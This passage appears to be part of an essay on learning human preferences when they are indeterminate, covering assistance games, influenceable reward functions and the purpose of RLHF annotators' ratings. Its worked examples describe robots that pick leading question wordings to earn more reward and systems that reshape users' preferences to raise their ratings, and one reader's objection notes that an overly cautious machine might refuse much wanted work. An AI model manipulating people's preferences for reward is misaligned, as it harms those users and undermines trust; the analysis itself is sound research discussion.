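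In the office example, Caprice can rule out a compromise. If 0.3 and 0.7 are the only sharpenings of Alice's preferences, ninety staples are best on one and ninety paperclips on the other. Fifty of each is best on neither, so the rule forbids it, although a robot that averaged the two sharpenings would make that batch. (If every value in between were also a sharpening, the rule would allow it.) Williams regards ruling out compromises as characteristic of his account. This may suit a person choosing between careers, since half of each could be worse than either. It seems wrong for an assistant, which would have to turn down a batch worth 50 on both sharpenings for one worth only 27 on one of them. Williams wanted to show how choosing this way could make sense, and doesn't claim to have proved that people should.

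Caprice also leads Alpha to a certain loss if he applies it one choice at a time. After he invests, the broker offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting would leave him with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. On the second sharpening, −95 is better than the −100 he would get by keeping the deal, so Caprice seems to allow him to accept. But if he had refused to invest at the start, he would have had +10 or −90, so he ends up 5 worse off either way. Alice also ends up worse off when she swaps the better-paid law job for philosophy and then philosophy for the worse-paid law job.

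Williams's remedy is to keep track of which sharpenings fit Alpha's past choices. When Alpha does something that is best on only some sharpenings, the others are ruled out, and his later choices must be best on one that remains. So once he has invested, he may not take the money back. An assistant that kept track of this for Alice would have a reason to warn her at the second swap.

Williams offers two interpretations of the score. It could be bookkeeping that leaves Alpha as undecided as before, or Alpha may have made up his mind by acting, even if he acted arbitrarily. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* extends the approach to people whose own values conflict, which is closer to Alice's position. On the second interpretation, it matters a great deal who acts. Alice can make up her mind by enrolling in a philosophy course, but if the robot chooses to enrol her, she still hasn't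 made up her mind.

### One question, two wordings

The robot can also affect what Alice says, because it chooses how to ask. Suppose it knows that she always gives an answer that implies a θ of 0.7 if it mentions papers blowing around the office, and one that implies 0.3 if it mentions long reports coming apart.

Asking her now gives the robot no information, because it can already predict her answer, so its probabilities should not change. A robot that wrongly assumed people report their θ regardless of how they are asked would become certain that θ is 0.7 after one question, or 0.3 after the other, and would think it had gained 13 in either case.

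The robot's designers might decide that if Alice has no deeper θ, her answer is the best available standard, and score the robot by whatever she says. Suppose also that the robot can now make 100 paperclips in a batch instead of 90.

| Batch | Reward if she answers 0.7 | Reward if she answers 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 paperclips | 70 | 30 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 27 | 63 |

The robot can earn 70 with the first wording but only 63 with the second, so it asks about papers blowing around. It doesn't lie, Alice answers sincerely, and she gets what she said she wanted. But she gets paperclips because the robot is slightly better at making them. If a fault cut its output to 80 paperclips, the robot would earn only 56 from them, so it would ask about reports and make staples instead.

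A robot scored by a hidden θ would have no incentive to engineer a person's answers, because it couldn't learn how to score well from an answer it had engineered. This is a good argument that assistance games discourage manipulation, as long as there is a hidden θ.

### Rewards that a machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods. It can change at every step, partly because of what the machine does. The person has an exact θ at each moment, so no single judgment is vague, but the model leaves open which moment's θ should count.

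Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. The office with two wordings is ambiguous in this sense, and so is their example of an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. If the system shows him the theories and adds up the ratings he gives at each step, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so over three or more steps it scores highest by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work in much the same way.

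They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible θs and can change permanently from one to the other. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than before it, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose Alice starts at 0.3, and a campaign that loses the robot 50 points would move her to 0.7 for good. Each batch would then earn 70 points instead of 63, so the robot would make up the loss by the eighth batch.

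Planning fewer steps ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the clicks come immediately, before the loss of trust.

Nor does it help much to choose a different moment's θ:

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the machine has an even freer hand |
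| The person at the start | They can't change their mind |
| The person they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them become wiser than that |
| One θ that the designers choose | Somebody has to justify the choice |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles the second row, because people rate replies only after reading them. A machine that follows someone's original wishes, as in the third row, can make them miserable, although this approach seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

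We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers as Bob's. The same table of rewards might describe a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil study algebra until he enjoys it.

### Stating the assumptions

The smallest change to current methods would be to keep the probabilities and state the assumptions behind them. An assistant would report that Alice probably prefers fruit if her morning regrets count for more than her evening choices, not just that she probably prefers fruit. That conditional claim can be true or false, and evidence bears on it. Every algorithm for assistance games would still work. For many everyday requests, the assumptions would hardly matter, because any sensible set would lead to the same action.

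These assumptions matter most when the evidence from Alice conflicts. Two designers who disagree about how to treat regret will build machines that order different desserts, each with high confidence. Publishing the assumptions lets Alice see why the orders differ, but doesn't give her a reason to accept either one. The designers could also assign a probability to each assumption. But if no fact makes one of the assumptions correct, these probabilities have the same problem as the ones they were meant to fix.

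### Acting only where the answers agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the machine doing nothing, according to every θ the person could have. Among such policies, the machine should choose one that can't be made better under one θ without becoming worse under another. The rule allows some influence, such as a good tutor's, as long as the person would approve of it before and after.

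The rule may exclude every policy except doing nothing. It does in Bob's case, because the Bob of today objects to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also count objections under every θ that some policy could produce, so the conspiracy theorist Bob might become can veto policies too, even if only the machine could have turned Bob into him. Excluding him would require deciding which influences are legitimate, and the rule was supposed to avoid that decision.

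The rule's recommendation also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the office has no supplies unless the robot makes some, all three batches in the table are better than nothing at both values of θ, but none beats another at both, so the rule doesn't choose between them. If the office has a standing order for fifty of each, each of the other two batches is worse than that order at one value of θ, so the robot has to keep the standing order. The rule would still let it switch to a machine that made 55 of each, which would be worth 55 whichever wording the robot had used.

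A robot that follows such a rule has to learn which reward functions to include. Benavoli and colleagues note that people comparing language model replies usually have to pick one of two, even if they find the two incomparable. Letting them mark the replies as incomparable would be an easy improvement, though some people would probably choose that option to avoid reading the replies.

### Building a reward function by rules

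Armstrong, in *Learning values, or defining them?*, compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored a goal with his hand. The teapot is either there or not, even if nobody ever finds out. Everyone already knows all the relevant facts about the match, and the answer depends on whether winning means being the official winner or scoring more goals within the rules.

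Researchers tend to write as if a person's reward function were a hidden fact, like the teapot, and they had a procedure for finding it. Armstrong thinks most of these procedures are really definitions. When a procedure gives a strange result, someone who believes in a hidden reward function will try to make the procedure more accurate, while someone who sees the procedure as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong says that asking this question helped him find flaws in several methods of learning values.

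His later plan, which combines a person's many partial preferences into one reward function, is openly a construction, but it also gives the machine something definite to be uncertain about. Once somebody has fixed the rules, there is a fact about what reward function they would produce from everything true of Alice. A machine that has seen only part of the evidence can assign probabilities to the possible results, and these add up to 1 because exactly one result is correct.

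The result depends heavily on the rules for combining evidence of a person's preferences. Suppose Alice has made ten remarks comparing her two careers. Seven favour law by one point each, and three favour philosophy by three points each. Counting remarks favours law by 7 to 3, while adding up points favours philosophy by 9 to 7. Alice may have a view about which rule is better, and Armstrong would include it, but another rule is then needed to set how much that view counts.

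The designers also have to decide whether to count remarks Alice makes after the machine is switched on. If they do, the machine can prompt her for more of the remarks that suit it, but if they don't, any later change in her opinions will be ignored.

### Comparing models of a person with each other

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines start aiming at it. If a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring back, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. People usually describe such failures as a gap between the measure and what the trainer really wanted, in this case a clean pool. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner asks what the law could mean for a machine that learns human values if people have no true values to compare its measure with.

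His answer is to compare inferred values with one another. Several reasonable models of a person will usually agree in familiar situations, but a machine that pursues one of them hard enough will reach situations where they disagree. In the office, the model with θ at 0.7 values a batch of p paperclips and q staples at 0.4 × (p − q) more than the model with θ at 0.3. The two agree about fifty of each, but differ by 40 points on 100 paperclips and by 400,000 on a million. Someone who believed in a true θ would want to know which model was right about the million, but Steiner would regard the size of the gap as a reason against making the million paperclips, because the idea of human preferences is breaking down there.

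If there is no single answer, the machine only has to stay within the range of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the people it serves, and model them in ways they would approve of. Steiner admits this is self-referential, because a machine needs some model of Alice before it can find out how she wants it to model her. He finds this acceptable, and it seems no worse than how people get to know each other.

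This proposal is much further from a working method than the others. Steiner lists unsolved problems, such as how to find anything resembling a person's preferences inside a large model of the world, and how to compare preferences across models that use different concepts. In the comments, a reader objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want machines to invent new technologies. A machine that avoided every situation in which models of people disagree might have to refuse much of the work people most want it to do.

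### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences should not be the target of alignment, because people construct them from values and reasons and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. Learning a reward function is still reasonable for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. An assistant that helps someone over many years, in every part of life, can't rely on that willingness.

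An assistant can allow for changes of preference that come from learning a fact. But people's preferences also change when they drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and their later preferences needn't be better informed than their earlier ones. For these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which for an assistant are the standards of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

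This deals rather well with the two wordings. Courts restrict leading questions, and survey designers try to avoid them, without needing a theory of what the witness or respondent would really have said. An assistant could follow a similar norm by asking Alice the question both ways and telling her that her answers conflict. A good careers adviser who saw that she was torn between law and philosophy would describe both fairly and leave the decision to her. The assistant would then be uncertain about what its role requires, and people could often tell it what that is.

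Norms can also leave questions unanswered. A rule against leading questions doesn't determine whether to mention salaries first, and people disagree about how far a good adviser should press someone to stick to a resolution. The negotiation also needs its own rules about who takes part and what happens if they don't agree. Designers who aim at norms have to state openly how a machine ought to treat people. Anyone who doubts that there are moral facts can still do this by treating the norms as agreements, but they can no longer present the task as pure psychology.

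### What an annotator's answer is for

Companies that train language models face the same question about the people who rate outputs. If an annotator had no preference until somebody asked, it isn't obvious why a model should learn from the answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence of a fact or of a community's views. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, as a jury or a small legislature would.

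The same votes mean different things on each of these. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators call a reply offensive:

| What the annotators are doing | What the 60 votes mean | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgments | The designers would probably call it offensive, and the other 40 got it wrong | The designers have a view |
| Giving evidence of a fact | It probably is offensive | There is a fact, and annotators are good at detecting it |
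| Giving evidence of a community's views | About 60 per cent of the community finds it offensive | The annotators are a fair sample |
| Exercising authority | The panel has decided, if majority rule is a fair way to decide | The panel is representative, and the designers have agreed to be bound |

Indeterminacy is the biggest problem for the second row. If nothing makes the reply offensive or inoffensive, more votes can't establish which it is. The third row still holds, because how a community divides is a fact even when the question that divides it has no answer. The last row doesn't need a prior answer. Coyne points out that people with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

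Most companies haven't said clearly which of these they intend. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Yet they told those annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the standards of the community, and the resulting data may mix all three.

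Some mixtures are also incoherent, such as treating annotators as representatives of the public while removing those who disagree with the company's staff. Coyne warns that a company which does this may seem to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control. He advises splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding what the answers to each are for. Authority is hard to obtain honestly, because a lone annotator has none and a panel has it only if its members are a random or representative selection, which crowdworkers seldom are.

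Alice's position is different when the question is about her own career, because she doesn't need to represent anybody. If she has no settled preference between law and philosophy, her answer can still decide the matter, though it can't be evidence of a preference. A machine could be uncertain about what she will decide. The two wordings would still be a problem for it, because a leading question would make her decision less fully her own, even though there would be no settled preference to measure wrongly.
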